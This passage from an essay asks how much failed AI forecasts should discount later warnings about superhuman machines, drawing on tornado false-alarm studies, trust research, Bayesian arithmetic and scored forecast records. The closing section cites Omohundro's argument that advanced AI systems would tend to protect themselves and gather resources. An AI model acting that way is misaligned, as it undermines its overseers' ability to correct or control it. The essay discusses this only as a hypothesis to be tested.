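Matthews published his reversal in 2026, eleven years after his article for *Vox*, and explained unusually clearly why he had made the mistake. In 2015 only a small community had seemed worried, and he assumed that if the danger were real, mainstream computer scientists would be issuing joint statements and insurers would be preparing for a shock. He also disliked anything that seemed like "futurism" and required a lot of imagination. He could take self-driving cars seriously because companies were already testing them. He doesn't mention the forecasts of the 1950s and 1960s. Their failure may have helped keep the worried community small, but if so,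 it affected him only indirectly.

Matthews now gives more weight to the views of people who took AI seriously in 2015 because of their record, though he still doubts some of their wilder predictions. He cites two of them, Ajeya Cotra and Peter Wildeford, whose predictions for 2025 were very accurate, although they underestimated how much money AI companies would make. He also mentions Leopold Aschenbrenner, who projected in 2024 that companies would invest $520 billion in AI infrastructure in 2026. The actual figure was on course for $650–700 billion.

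He may have a conflict of interest, since he works for the funder formerly known as Open Philanthropy, which supports research on AI risks. His evidence also concerns how fast AI would grow, and gives little indication of whether people could control a superhuman machine. Someone who predicted the industry's spending correctly deserves more trust about next year's spending, and perhaps about when such machines will arrive. But those successes don't prove that the machines would be dangerous, and people were also wrong to treat Simon's failures as proof that there was no danger.

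## Do audiences in general stop believing those who were wrong before?

Critics such as Dreyfus and Geist cited old failures in print to argue against new warnings. Most people who heard the founders' forecasts left no record of their reaction, so the best guide is research on how ordinary people respond when a source has been wrong. Much of this research concerns tornado warnings. About three in four American tornado warnings are false alarms, and forecasters have long worried that this will lead the public to ignore them.

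### Tornado warnings

The National Weather Service's false-alarm ratio is the share of its tornado warnings that expire without a tornado touching down in the warned area. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, found that American tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 killed and injured more people where this ratio was higher, other things being equal. An increase of one standard deviation in the ratio, roughly a typical difference between areas, went with 12% to 29% more deaths and 14% to 32% more injuries.

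This is what we would expect if people had learned to ignore warnings, but casualty counts don't record how people responded to them. For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) telephoned 804 households within about a month of each of 17 weather events between 2008 and 2010. They asked whether people had done anything to protect themselves, and how common false alarms were in their area on a scale from 1 to 10.

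People in counties with higher false-alarm ratios were less likely to have acted. In the statistical model, each ten-percentage-point increase in the ratio lowered the odds of acting by about 18%. If 60% of people in one county acted, the model would predict about 55% in an otherwise similar county whose ratio was ten points higher.

Yet the respondents had little idea how often the warnings were wrong. About 65% rated the frequency of false alarms at 1 or 2 out of 10, although more than half of the warnings in most areas had been false. Once Trainor and colleagues took other factors into account, the actual ratio didn't predict people's estimates of it, and those estimates didn't predict whether people acted.

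That is odd, because the neighbours in the fable stop coming when they remember the boy's lies. Perhaps people lose their sense of urgency without keeping count. Or counties with many false alarms may differ in some way the survey didn't measure, such as the kind of storms they get. Only 11% of the sampled numbers led to an interview, and the sample had too many women and older people. The researchers urged significant caution about the result.

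A larger study, *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019), did not find the same effect in four online surveys of 4,162 people in the southeastern United States. Respondents also thought warnings were more accurate than they were, but a county's actual false alarm ratio didn't predict whether people took protective action. About 30% of respondents lived in counties where every warning over five years had been a false alarm. People who thought false alarms were common were more likely to act, possibly because people who follow the weather closely notice more false alarms and also take more precautions.

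Two other pieces of evidence favour a cry-wolf effect. Ripberger, Silva and colleagues (2015), in *False Alarms and Missed Events*, linked false alarms and missed tornadoes to lower trust in the National Weather Service, and lower trust to weaker intentions to respond to a future tornado. After a tornado killed 158 people in Joplin, Missouri, in 2011, the service concluded that frequent sirens had made many residents complacent, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*. But people may not act as they intend to, and those explaining a disaster afterwards may settle on a familiar story.

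### An experiment with road salt

Researchers can vary the number of false alarms in an experiment while keeping most other things the same. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) had students decide whether to salt a town's roads on a series of winter nights. The details are in LeClerc's doctoral dissertation, *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (2014), which analysed data from 354 participants.

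Each student decided whether to salt the roads on 60 nights, 18 of which turned out to be freezing. Salting cost $1,000 of play money, and leaving the roads unsalted on a freezing night cost $5,000, so salting was worthwhile whenever the chance of freezing was at least 20%. Most of the students got advice from a computer program. For some, the program was overcautious and recommended salting at a 10% chance of freezing. For others, the threshold was 20%, 30% or 40%.

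| Adviser recommends salt at | Recommendations in 60 nights | False alarms | Freezing nights missed | Average trust (1 to 6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 | 38 | 0 | 2.33 |
| 20% | 45 | 29 | 2 | 2.63 |
| 30% | 30 | 18 | 6 | 2.74 |
| 40% | 15 | 8 | 11 | 2.76 |

The students trusted the adviser more when it raised fewer false alarms, but they didn't always follow the advice of an adviser they trusted. LeClerc compared their choices with those of students who had no adviser and found that the 20% and 30% advisers had a clear influence. The 40% adviser, which had the highest trust rating, had none, possibly because it missed more than half of the freezing nights. So a poll of how much people trust AI experts may be a poor predictor of whether they would act on a warning.

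Even the best adviser, which used the 20% rule, was wrong on 29 of the 45 nights when it recommended salt, but its students would still have saved money by following it.

Half of the advised students also saw the probability of freezing each night. Although both groups' advisers raised the same number of false alarms, the students who saw the probabilities had higher average trust (2.74, compared with 2.49 for those who saw only the advice), followed the advice more closely and made better decisions.

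Researchers have since disagreed about what this experiment found. Lim and colleagues cite it as evidence that false alarms have no effect, because reducing them slightly made no significant difference. But according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests*, LeClerc and Joslyn said they had found a significant but moderate cry-wolf effect. Both descriptions are partly right, because very high false-alarm rates did harm but small changes made little difference.

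### Confident people who turn out to be wrong

*Advice Taking in Decision Making* (Yaniv and Kleinberger, 2000) measured how much weight people gave to advice in three studies and how much they would pay for it in a fourth. People formed opinions of advisers quickly and revised them unevenly, so a good reputation may be easier to lose than to gain. If AI researchers' reputations work this way, Deep Blue's victory in 1997 would have repaired only part of the damage from the missed deadline of 1967.

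When people have no record to go on, they often treat confidence as a sign of accuracy, according to research cited in *Trust is a two way street*. This gives forecasters a reason to sound certain. But in two experiments reported in *Calibration Trumps Confidence as a Basis for Witness Credibility* (2007), Elizabeth Tenney and colleagues found that an error hurt witnesses' credibility more when they had been confident about the mistaken testimony than when they had been unsure of it. After an error, a less confident witness could end up more credible than a confident one.

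Tenney and colleagues think that listeners judge how well a person's confidence matches what she knows. Suppose two witnesses are certain about a robber's face, and both get the colour of his car wrong. The first was certain about the colour, while the second was unsure. The first witness's certainty proved unreliable, so it counts for less when she describes the face. The second was unsure about the detail she got wrong, so her certainty about the face is still worth something.

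Colombe Vullioud, Hugo Mercier and colleagues came to a similar view in *Confidence as an Expression of Commitment* (2017). They treat confidence as a pledge, in which a more confident speaker stakes more of his reputation on being right. He persuades more people at first but loses more trust if he is wrong.

Simon's chess prediction fits this account well. People remembered "within ten years" because it was so definite, which also made it easy to use against him. Licklider gave a range of "10 or 500" years, which impressed few people but caused no embarrassment.

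Warnings, like promises, can be less effective when they are stated with too much confidence. In *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?*, a study of a forecasting game in which players decided whether to take precautions, flat recommendations worked less well than probabilities. The flat recommendations implied a false certainty, which made them more vulnerable to the cry-wolf effect. Forecasts that gave both a recommendation and a probability had most of the advantages of each. On this evidence, I. J. Good's "more probable than not" in 1965 should have damaged his credibility less than his guess of 1978, if readers noticed the difference.

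Listeners also care whether a mistake was honest. In two laboratory experiments, people used advice less when they suspected the adviser of dishonesty than when they suspected incompetence. In a study of tornado warnings, Trainor and colleagues asked people to describe a false alarm. 41% described a reasonable warning about something that didn't happen. Another 35% described a warning issued without good cause, and a few of these accused the forecasters of lying.

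Calling a forecast "hype" is a similar accusation, since it suggests that somebody exaggerated to sell something. An audience that remembers Simon as a salesman should therefore discount his successors' forecasts more than one that remembers him as an honest optimist, even though his own forecasts were equally wrong either way.

### From tornadoes to thinking machines

Tornado warnings are frequent and quickly tested, whereas the famous AI forecasts were few and were for ten, twenty or thirty years ahead. A 40-year-old who read Minsky's textbook in 1967 would have been nearly 70 before "a generation" had clearly passed. By then, many readers must have died or forgotten the forecast.

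Respondents in both tornado surveys badly misjudged the accuracy of warnings for their own area. Few members of the public probably kept better track of predictions about AI. Most probably learned of the failed forecasts only from critics and journalists, who tend to pick the boldest failures. How strongly the public discounted AI claims may therefore have depended more on how often people were reminded of the failures than on how often AI researchers were wrong.

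Some differences should make people discount AI forecasts more heavily than tornado warnings. About a quarter of tornado warnings come true, and nobody doubts that tornadoes exist. Forecasts of human-level machines failed for decades without a single success, and each failure gave people some reason to doubt that such machines were possible. The closest parallel in the tornado research is the group in Lim and colleagues' surveys whose counties had only false alarms for five years, though even they had surely seen real tornadoes on television.

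Ignoring a warning about AI also did people no immediate harm, whereas a family that ignores a tornado warning may die that night. A reader who dismissed Good's 1970 paper was no worse off the next day, and most readers could have done little about the warning anyway.

The tornado studies look at how failed warnings affect people's response to later warnings, whereas most of the famous AI failures were promises, and this difference is the hardest to allow for. Someone who has heard too many promises may decide that AI researchers always exaggerate what machines can do, and then discount their warnings too. But they could also decide that these researchers love their machines too much to see the risks, and so might take it more seriously when one of them admits to being afraid. We can't tell from the weather research which reaction is more common.

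### Evidence from AI itself

In *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2017), Eric Horvitz, who set up the 2009 panel, and Ethan Fast studied thirty years of AI coverage in the *New York Times*, starting in 1986. Discussion of AI rose sharply after 2009 and was consistently more optimistic than pessimistic. Worries about losing control of AI grew in the last years of the study.

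The failures of the 1960s and the bust of the late 1980s didn't permanently stop a leading newspaper from printing fears about uncontrollable machines. Those failures may still have delayed the fears or made them milder. Fast and Horvitz couldn't test this, because they had no comparable thirty years in which the founders hadn't made their forecasts. AI also improved a great deal over the period, and Bostrom's book and the public figures who endorsed it gave reporters something new to write about. Journalists may also report a fear because it makes a good story, whether or not they or their readers share it.

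Survey experiments come closer to measuring what changes people's minds. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi published three in 2025, with 10,800 participants in total, in *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms*. They showed people news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society, or stressed its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about immediate harms, which still worried them much more.

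This is some evidence against the strongest version of the credibility discount, in which the public has stopped listening after so many failed predictions. If that were true, a few headlines shouldn't have made anyone more concerned. A milder discount could still exist, because people might have become even more concerned if AI forecasters had a better record. Concern that people report a minute after reading a headline also may not last until the next day.

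Neither study tested the effect of a failed AI forecast. Fast and Horvitz didn't compare readers who knew about old failures with readers who didn't, and Hoes and Gilardi varied the headlines but not the track records of the people making the claims. The case that failed AI forecasts make the public doubt later warnings therefore rests on what individual critics have written and on an analogy with weather forecasters, witnesses and advisers.

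### One person's error and a whole field

Most of the adviser research measures trust in the person who was wrong, not in others in the same field. Tornado warnings are weak evidence that distrust can spread, because residents seldom know which forecaster issued a warning and have to judge the service as a whole. But it is fairly reasonable to judge those forecasters together because they work for one organisation and use much the same methods, whereas Simon and Good shared neither an employer nor a method.

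A researcher could test for this spread by telling some people about Simon's missed deadlines and telling others nothing about the past. Everyone would then read a new warning, either about superhuman machines from a scientist who trains neural networks or about a pandemic from a biologist. If hearing about Simon lowers trust in both scientists equally, people have become more suspicious of alarming experts in general. If it lowers trust in the AI scientist more, they are holding Simon's error against his field.

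The experiment would need roughly 800 people in each of its four groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of a fifth of a standard deviation, which is usually considered a small effect. Here, that would mean Simon's record lowers belief in the AI scientist by that much more than it lowers belief in the biologist. For comparison, the gap in trust between the most and least trusted salt advisers was a little under half a standard deviation.

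A study should ask participants separately about feasibility, timing and danger. If Simon's missed dates made people think the machines would be safer once built, that would be much better evidence that distrust spreads than if people only expected a longer wait.

Written dismissals can also serve as evidence if the target had little to do with Simon. Weizenbaum's target, Feigenbaum, was Simon's former student, so a critic who used Simon's forecasts to dismiss Geoffrey Hinton would be a better example. To show that this was a habit rather than a few people's debating tactic, somebody would have to collect a representative sample of dismissals and count how many used other people's failed forecasts against the target.

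## How far should failed forecasts lower belief in new ones?

The experiments on trust measured how much people discount a source that has been wrong. How much they should discount it is partly a question of arithmetic, and the answer depends heavily on what they believed before the error.

### Three missed dates

Suppose an AI researcher is either informed, in which case half of his predicted dates are right, or uninformed, in which case a tenth are. A listener considers the two equally likely. The researcher then gets three dates wrong.

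An informed forecaster would miss all three about 12.5% of the time (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5), and an uninformed one about 72.9% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). The listener started at even odds, so the chance that the researcher is informed is now 12.5 / (12.5 + 72.9), or about 15%, down from 36% after the first miss and 24% after the second.

At first, any date the researcher gave had a 30% chance of being right, the average of 50% and 10%. After three misses, his next date has a chance of about 16%. His credibility has fallen by nearly half, but 16% is still too high to ignore if the forecast is about something important.

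Failed forecasts should lower belief in new ones less if the failures reflect a single mistake, as with I. J. Good's four forecasts of much the same machine, or if the task is so hard that informed people usually fail at it too. If informed forecasters get only one date in five right, three misses still leave a 41% chance that the researcher is informed.

Most people who warned about superhuman machines after 1970 hadn't made any of the founders' forecasts, so the listener also has to decide how much one researcher's failures should count against another. Suppose a second researcher offers a date. The listener thinks it equally likely that AI researchers are all informed or all uninformed, because they share methods and training, and that the first one's record is irrelevant to the second. The chance that the second researcher is informed is then halfway between 15% and 50%, or about 32%,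 and his date has a 23% chance of coming true, compared with 30% without the first researcher's failures. If the second researcher used a very different method, the figure should stay closer to 30%.

If the listener believes the machines would be dangerous only because the researcher says so, the three misses should lower that belief. Suppose she thinks his warning has an 80% chance of being right if he is informed and a 40% chance if he isn't. If the misses lower her confidence that he is informed from 50% to 15%, her belief in the danger should fall from 60% to 46%. If she has examined his argument and found it sound, she has much less reason to lower her belief.

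### Seventeen years without a machine

Even if nobody had ever predicted a date, the absence of a human-level machine would be some evidence about how hard it is to build one. Lighthill's report came out in 1973, 17 years after the Dartmouth workshop. Some of his correspondents thought machines might surpass people by 2000, which was 27 years away.

In one model, each year of research has the same unknown chance of producing a human-level machine. A standard way to represent this uncertainty is to imagine that the listener had already seen one successful year and *v* failed ones before the research began. The chance of success in the first real year is then 1/(v+1). After *n* real years of failure, the chance of success in the next year is 1/(v+n+1), and the chance of another failure is (v+n)/(v+n+1).

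To find the chance of *m* more failures in a row, multiply the chances for each year:

(v+n)/(v+n+1) × (v+n+1)/(v+n+2) × … × (v+n+m−1)/(v+n+m)

Each denominator except the last cancels with the next numerator, which leaves (v+n)/(v+n+m). The chance that the machine arrives within *m* years is therefore:

1 − (v+n)/(v+n+m) = m/(v+n+m)

(In statistical terms, the prior is a beta distribution. It gives a yearly chance *p* the density v(1−p)^(v−1), so that if v is 1, every value of *p* is equally likely.)

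With m = 27 and n = 17, the formula gives these results:

| Chance in the first year | Arrival within 27 years, before any failures | Arrival within 27 years, after 17 failures | Chance that it is impossible, if it began at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 (v = 1) | 96% | 60% | 67% |
| 1 in 20 (v = 19) | 59% | 43% | 17% |
| 1 in 100 (v = 99) | 21% | 19% | 12% |
| 1 in 300 (v = 299) | 8.3% | 7.9% | 10.5% |

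The two middle columns assume that the machine is possible, but the last column does not. If the first-year chance is 1 in 2, a possible machine has only a 1 in 18 chance of staying unbuilt for 17 years, so the failures are strong evidence that the machine is impossible. If the first-year chance is 1 in 300, a possible machine would stay unbuilt that long about 95% of the time, so the failures are very weak evidence of that.

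The second row gives the machine an even chance of arriving in the first 19 years, which is about as optimistic as Simon's forecast of 1960. Someone who began with that view should have become noticeably more doubtful by 1973, but would still have given a possible machine a 43% chance of arriving by 2000. The failed forecasts gave almost no reason for doubt to anyone who had always expected the work to take centuries.

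### Davidson's priors

Davidson (2021) started from the same model in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for Open Philanthropy. He asked what someone who had gone into isolation in 1956 should expect if they learned each year only how much effort had gone into AI and that nobody had yet built programs able to do virtually any mental task as well and as cheaply as a human.

With v = 1, the model is Laplace's rule of succession. Pierre-Simon Laplace used it to estimate the probability that the sun will rise tomorrow, given only that it has risen every day so far. After 64 years of failure in AI, the rule gives a 20% chance of success by 2036, since 16/(1+64+16) is about 0.20. Davidson rejected this estimate because the same rule gives the researchers of 1956 a 50% chance of success in their first year and a 91% chance within ten years, and very ambitious projects rarely go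 so well.

He preferred a first-year chance between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, with 1 in 300 as his central estimate. He based this range on comparisons between AI and other kinds of technical progress. For example, he listed 11 ambitious goals that scientists and engineers had reached, which took a median of 75 years. He called all these comparisons fairly weak and thought a reasonable person could differ from him by a factor of three or more.

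If the chance of success in the first year was 1 in 300, the chance of success between 2020 and 2036 is 4%. Without the previous 64 years of failure, the chance over a 16-year period would have been 5%, so those failures lowered it by less than one percentage point. Davidson concluded that the failure so far is not strong evidence against success by 2036. Anyone who put the chance well below 5% must have thought from the beginning that the job would probably take hundreds or thousands of years.

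Davidson also counted attempts by the growth in research effort or computing power. He expected both to grow quickly, so the years to 2036 would contain unusually many attempts. This raised his central estimates to 8% and 15%. He then combined the methods, with a small allowance for the possibility that such machines will never exist, and arrived at about 8% by 2036. Other choices he found plausible gave anything from 1% to 18%.

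One commenter on *Grokking Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a post explaining Davidson's model, calls the model useless because AI research has no clear "first trial" whose chance of success anyone could state. Davidson had already argued that his results depend on the numbers he chose, not on whether research proceeds by separate trials. He is probably right, but then his results depend mostly on a guess about how hard the problem looked in 1956.

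Evidence about AI itself can't settle that guess, because it is mainly a judgement about how technology usually develops. Similarly, *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) argues that people who dispute whether human-level AI would transform society disagree less about the technology than about the history of technological change.

A more serious limitation, which Davidson acknowledged, is that the model leaves out evidence of how close researchers are to succeeding. It counts both a program that can barely stack blocks and one that can write working software as failures. He offered the model as a starting point, and it is acceptable as one, but 8% is not a reasonable final answer in 2026. *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, a later forum post that invites readers to refute it, accuses Open Philanthropy of having held "bad AI timelines" and of letting them control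 where its money went.

### The collection of old forecasts

Judging the field by its whole record, and not just a few famous misses, requires a list of forecasts. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) uses a list of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, collected by researchers at the Singularity Institute. Of these, 95 gave some indication of when human-level machines would arrive. Armstrong reduced each one to a single year, usually by taking the middle of any range.

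The predictions often differed by fifty years. Armstrong and Sotala took this as strong evidence that the experts were not predicting well, since people with real insight should mostly agree. They also thought experts generally do badly at this kind of task, because a person who predicts human-level machines gets no feedback for decades and can't practise.

One popular joke about AI forecasts is that forecasters expect the machines to arrive just in time to save them from death. The predictions tested didn't support this, since only 12 of 55 fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death. Another joke is that AI is always about twenty years away. This did a little better, but only 21 of 62 expert predictions, about a third, fell 16 to 25 years ahead.

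By 2012, 15 of the 95 predictions had failed. Armstrong and Sotala noticed that these looked much like the predictions still open, and thought the newer ones might suffer from the same errors. This is a weak argument, because the length of a forecast affected which group it fell into. A prediction made in 1990 for 2060 could not have failed by 2012, so the failed group was bound to contain mostly short forecasts. Armstrong and Sotala also judged that experts and non-experts made similar forecasts, but they based this on looking at graphs.

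AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* describes how another group of researchers cleaned up the list. They removed duplicates, survey results that the list had counted as individual predictions, repeated predictions by the same person within ten years, and some entries that weren't about general AI. They also added a few missing entries and ended with 65 predictions. They did not retest Armstrong and Sotala's comparison of experts with non-experts.

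In the cleaned list, people who wrote before 2000 and people who wrote later predicted similar waits for human-level machines, except in the six predictions from before 1980. All six gave a wait shorter than the median of 30 years, which would happen by chance only about once in 64 times. These early forecasters seem to have been unusually optimistic, so their misses are a poor guide to how far off later forecasters will be.

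AI Impacts also found that people who volunteer a forecast in public give dates roughly ten years earlier than similar people who answer a survey. The comparison is rough, but the gap makes sense, because someone with an exciting view has more reason to publish it. AI Impacts' *AI Timelines* adds that experts on AI probably expect it too soon, because optimists are more likely to enter the field, and estimates this bias at decades. A listener who knew about these biases could add some years to a public forecast even if no forecast had ever failed.

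Muehlhauser thought even the cleaned list was too narrow to support strong conclusions. On his page for Open Philanthropy, he wrote that about 70% of the forecasts came from three groups: the earliest AI scientists, the futurists of the 1990s and Kruel's interviewees. He counted 46 forecasts from these groups and 29 from other people, which adds up to 75, but the list has 65. The 29 is probably a mistake for 19, since 46 out of 65 is about 70%.

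On either count, well over half of the list comes from three groups. Most of Kruel's interviews also appeared on a website that was created by the institute that paid for the search. If people in one circle copy each other's assumptions, their errors are not independent evidence about the field.

Many old forecasts are also too vague to score. Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* gives this as one reason it is hard to learn much from past attempts to predict ten or more years ahead. Newer forecasts can have the same problem. The list in jessicata's *2025 in AI predictions* includes a forecast that compares the abilities of AI systems in late 2026 or early 2027 with those of Nobel Prize winners. Some readers took it to mean that the systems would make prize-winning discoveries, but a commenter pointed out that it covers only tasks that would take a laureate hours or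 days, perhaps weeks.

### Pessimists who were wrong

Confident denials have failed too, from Rutherford's dismissal of atomic power as "moonshine" to Dreyfus's view in 1972 that chess programs were close to their limit. After Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997, the astrophysicist Piet Hut told the *New York Times* that it might be a hundred years or longer before a computer beat people at the board game Go. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, in 2016.

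In 2004 the economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane cited a left turn across oncoming traffic as an example of a task that would be very hard to reduce to rules for a computer. Six years later, Google announced that its experimental cars had been driving themselves on public roads, with a person behind the wheel in case of trouble.

These examples are hand-picked, like the founders' famous misses. Surveys and tournaments are fairer evidence because their organisers collect every participant's forecast before anyone knows the answer.

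Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compares the dates AI experts predicted in a survey with what happened. The experts expected programs to write simple Python code, such as a procedure for sorting a list, in 2026, but programs could do it in 2021. Programs could also give good answers to questions with no definite answer in 2022, four years earlier than predicted. But the experts had also expected machines to beat the best human players of the video game Angry Birds by 2020 and to fold laundry as well as people by about 2021, and neither had happened when the magazine published its table. Adding years to every forecast, or subtracting them, would therefore have made some of the errors worse.

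The direction of error has also changed over time. In 2019 Open Philanthropy paid the forecasting site Metaculus to ask its users about AI progress. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) mentions a July 2021 analysis that found weak and inconclusive evidence of a bias towards expecting faster progress. But according to Planned Obsolescence, a blog about the future of AI, most experts were surprised by how quickly language models improved in 2022 and 2023.

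The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, ran a tournament in 2022 for specialists and for "superforecasters", people with excellent records on short-range questions. The headline of the *Vox* article *A tournament tried to test how well experts could forecast AI progress* (2025) adds, "They were all wrong." One question was whether an AI system would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The superforecasters gave this a 2.3% chance and the specialists 8.6%. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025, so the superforecasters' excellent record on elections and wars evidently did not help them much in predicting AI.

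### Forecasts for 2025

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares what AI achieved by the end of 2025 with the forecasts of 421 people surveyed around the start of that year. The respondents were the sort of people whom skeptics accuse of believing hype. Half expected machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something extremely bad, such as human extinction.

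| What they forecast for 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, research problems in machine learning (1 = human expert) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, repairs to real software | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, computer security contests | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, everyday computer tasks | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
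| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's most important problem | 2% | 0.6% |

The forecasters were close on two of the tests, too low on two and too high on one. They badly underestimated revenue and overestimated how much the public would worry. OpenAI raised its own rating of its models' chemical, biological and nuclear risks from "medium" to "high", which the forecasters had given only a 30% chance.

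Many forecasters also gave a range that they were 80% sure would contain the answer. On three of the five tests, more than 85% of these ranges contained it, so people were slightly too cautious. On revenue, only 58% did. Even the group most inclined to expect rapid change was too confident that the companies would earn less than they did.

One-year forecasts are much easier than Simon's because people can extend a recent trend, but they help little in choosing between long-range views. Epoch AI found no significant difference in accuracy at predicting test scores between respondents who expected machines to surpass people by 2030 and those who expected this later. A person can predict next year's test scores well and still be wrong about whether high scores lead to human-level machines.

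*AI 2027*, the scenario that officials were already calling wrong in August 2025, had a mixed first year. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* reports that OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. But the scenario had a company reaching a $500 billion valuation in June 2025, and OpenAI reached it in October. The speed-up that AI gives to AI research was also behind schedule, mainly because the group had revised its estimate of the initial speed-up. The group was grading its own predictions, which were only months old, and the scenario was faster than its median expectation.

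Some predictions about what AI would not yet be able to do have also held up. *Hurtling through 2026* revisits one about the computer card game Slay the Spire. AI programs can play it without help, but in one project they won six of ten games at the lowest difficulty and none of 21 at a level two steps higher. A top human player with fifty hours of practice would do far better.

### What a justified discount covers

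This record gives a listener good reason to distrust any exact date for human-level machines. Armstrong and Sotala recommended greater uncertainty. A listener who follows their advice on hearing a forecast of 2035 would spread the chances over a much longer period, which makes 2055 more believable but also leaves some chance of a date before 2035. Moving the date to 2055 on the grounds that forecasters are always too early would be another exact forecast, with no better evidence.

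This kind of discount is a reason to doubt a warning's deadline, but it gives little reason to dismiss the whole warning. It also doesn't support the claim that there is plenty of time, which is itself a forecast, and forecasts of that kind have failed repeatedly since 2021.

After the early forecasts failed, only people who had expected success almost at once should have become much less confident that superhuman machines were feasible. The failures should also count for less as better evidence appears. In 1973 the 17 years of failure were among the best evidence anyone had, because the programs could do so little. In 2026 people can test what AI systems do and measure how quickly they improve, so Simon's missed deadline of 1967 adds almost nothing.

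Claims about danger need evidence of their own. Armstrong and Sotala classed statements about how AI systems would behave separately from statements about when they would arrive. Their example was a 2008 paper by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, who argued that advanced AI systems with very different goals would tend to protect themselves and gather resources unless their designers prevented it. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) also includes the paper as one of its five case studies. Researchers can look for self-protection and resource gathering in existing systems. Finding them would make Omohundro's argument more credible, and repeatedly failing to find them in capable systems would make it less credible, regardless of how many forecast arrival dates have been wrong.
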